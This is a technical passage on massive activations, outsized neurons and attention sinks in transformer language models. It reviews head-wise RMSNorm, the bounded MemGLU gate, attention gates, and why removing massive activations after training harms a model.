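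A low peak is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't rule out outsized neurons. In a model with an extra normalisation at the output, one outsized neuron could still determine the direction of a block's output while the normalisation limits the output's length. Attention gates might prevent outsized neurons from forming, or they might change the first token's vector so that existing ones never respond to it. Computing the weight norms of these models would show whether they contain outsized neurons.

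### Normalising the output of each head

Li and colleagues tried to remove what they regard as the source of the problem, the higher variance of the first token's attention output. They rescaled each head's output $o$ before the output matrix combines the heads:

$$\hat o=\frac{o}{\text{RMS}(o)}\odot\lambda$$

The vector $\lambda$ contains learned scales that all heads share. This head-wise RMSNorm gives every head's output the same length at every position, apart from the effect of $\lambda$. It also stops heads that concentrate on a few tokens from dominating heads that average over many.

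They trained models with 152 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, using four random seeds for each design. The last two rows are averages over layers.

| | Standard | Head-wise RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.781 ± 0.011 | 2.742 ± 0.007 |
| Dominance ratio of the first token | 82.7 ± 8.1 | 33.7 ± 2.7 |
| Effective rank | 344 ± 16 | 446 ± 5 |

The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the model's vectors actually use. The improvement in loss corresponds to a drop in perplexity of about 4 per cent and is several times larger than the variation between seeds. Attention to the first token also fell substantially.

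The lower loss with head-wise RMSNorm does not necessarily come from weaker outliers. Li and colleagues also trained a model with sigmoid in place of softmax, so its attention weights did not have to sum to one. This also suppressed the sink and kept the dominance ratio low, but the model learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than the standard model. Head-wise RMSNorm may help mainly because it balances the heads. It still leaves a dominance ratio of 33.7, well above the value of about 5 for a random vector.

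Even the standard model has a much milder form of the phenomenon than Llama-2-7B, whose average massive activations imply a ratio above 1,000. Li and colleagues list the small scale as a limitation, and they don't report whether the new models have outsized neurons.

### A gate that closes again

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, changed the gate itself. SiLU keeps growing as its input grows, and this lets a gated neuron multiply two large readings. Their replacement, MemGLU, uses

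$$\phi(z)=c_0\,\tanh(z)\,\text{sech}(z)$$

For positive inputs, this function rises to a peak of $0.5\,c_0$ at about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. The constant $c_0$ is set so that the gate's output is typically about as large as SiLU's at the start of training. A very large pre-activation therefore closes the neuron, and the neuron's activation can never exceed $0.5\,c_0$ times the up reading.

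In pairs of runs with the same initial weights and data order, the two designs performed almost equally. MemGLU's loss was 0.11 per cent lower with 9 million parameters and 0.12 per cent higher with 30 million. At each size, the difference had the same sign for all three seeds.

Ge and colleagues then capped, smoothly reduced or removed the positive side of the gate in the trained SwiGLU models, without training them further.

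| Increase in loss | Cap | Smooth reduction | Outright removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 0.032 | 0.093 | 0.403 |
| 30 million parameters | 0.122 | 0.303 | 0.960 |

The largest increase multiplies the perplexity by 2.6. In the larger SwiGLU model, 5.0 per cent of gate inputs lay beyond 0.88, but they supplied 54.9 per cent of the summed squared activations. In MemGLU, which reaches nearly the same loss, 4.0 per cent of gate inputs lay beyond 0.88 and supplied 8.6 per cent.

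These models are tiny, and the larger SwiGLU model's loss of 3.55 corresponds to a perplexity of about 35. The small disadvantage at 30 million parameters could grow or disappear in larger models. The study also doesn't measure massive activations. MemGLU makes them harder to produce, but a neuron with a moderate pre-activation and a very long up row could still write a large value.

### A useful constant or a by-product

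According to Li and colleagues, Bondarenko and colleagues argued in 2023 that massive activations and attention sinks let an attention head do almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. In Llama-2-7B, such a head still adds a nearly constant vector at every later position. If this account is right, the neurons with very large weights help provide a default target for attention, and training strengthens them because the default is useful.

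The attention gates provide the best evidence for this view. They multiply a head's output by a number computed from the current token, which gives the model a direct way to switch the head off. When each head or channel had its own gate, sinks became rare and massive activations nearly vanished. With a fixed gate, which cannot respond to the text, 41 per cent of heads still had a sink and activations peaked at 1,884. Sinks and massive activations also remained when the gates depended only on a token's position or embedding. Gates therefore seem to replace the sink only when they can switch heads off according to context.

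Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the link between massive activations and attention sinks as largely a by-product of architecture. Models they trained with an extra normalisation had as many sinks as the standard model but far smaller activations, and their perplexity was no worse. They also trained models in which only later positions counted towards the loss. When positions before 1,024 did not count, sinks became much rarer and the peak activation rose tenfold. When positions before 2,048 did not count, only 1.2 per cent of heads had a sink, but the peak activation was still 7,193.

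Those last runs are evidence against any claim that the size of a massive activation reflects how much the model needs a sink. The activations may still have been useful, since a few heads had sinks and the model may have used the constant in some other way.

The two accounts mostly explain different things, and Li and colleagues call their structural explanation complementary to the functional one. The causal mask makes the first token easy to single out, and RMSNorm turns a vector with a few huge entries into a nearly constant one. During training, the model can then learn to use that constant wherever a head needs a default. The evidence that the sink has a function is fairly strong. The enormous size of the activations looks more like a by-product, because it varies from under 100 to over 40,000 between models with similar perplexity.

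It is less clear whether the outsized neurons have a function of their own. In a standard model, they are one way to produce a useful constant. Models with a different design work without the massive activation, and perhaps without the neurons. But the comparison relies mainly on perplexity after 100 billion training tokens, which could miss differences in how the models handle long texts or reasoning.

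### Removable before training, vital after it

It may seem contradictory that a model trained without massive activations performs normally, while a trained model can collapse when someone removes them. The two experiments compare different things. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights that training finds when massive activations can form, and $\theta_0$ the weights it finds when they can't. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta,1)$ and $\mathcal{L}(\theta,0)$ be the loss with and without them. Then

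$$\text{prevented from the start:}\quad \mathcal{L}(\theta_0,0)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,1)\approx 0$$

$$\text{removed afterwards:}\quad \mathcal{L}(\theta_1,0)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,1)\gg 0$$

In the first comparison, all the other weights also develop differently. In the second, the other weights stay the same, although they were trained with a constant that is now missing.

In Llama-2-7B, the query weights of many heads match the nearly constant key of the first token. Removing the massive activation changes that key, so the heads attend more to ordinary tokens and add vectors that later layers did not receive in training. A model with input-dependent attention gates doesn't have this problem because its heads learned to switch off through the gates instead.

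The MemGLU study compares limiting the positive side of the gate from the start of training with suppressing it after training, in the same small models. It does not make this comparison for massive activations. At 30 million parameters, training with the bounded gate from the start raised the loss by 0.004. Suppressing the positive side in a trained SwiGLU model raised it by 0.122 to 0.960, or 28 to 220 times as much.

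The fine-tuning experiment by Oh, Shin and Oh on Llama-3-8B showed that the dependence is also partly reversible. A developer who wants a model without massive activations can therefore choose a different normalisation or add attention gates before training. Anyone who prunes or compresses an existing model has to preserve the constant or retrain the weights that rely on it.
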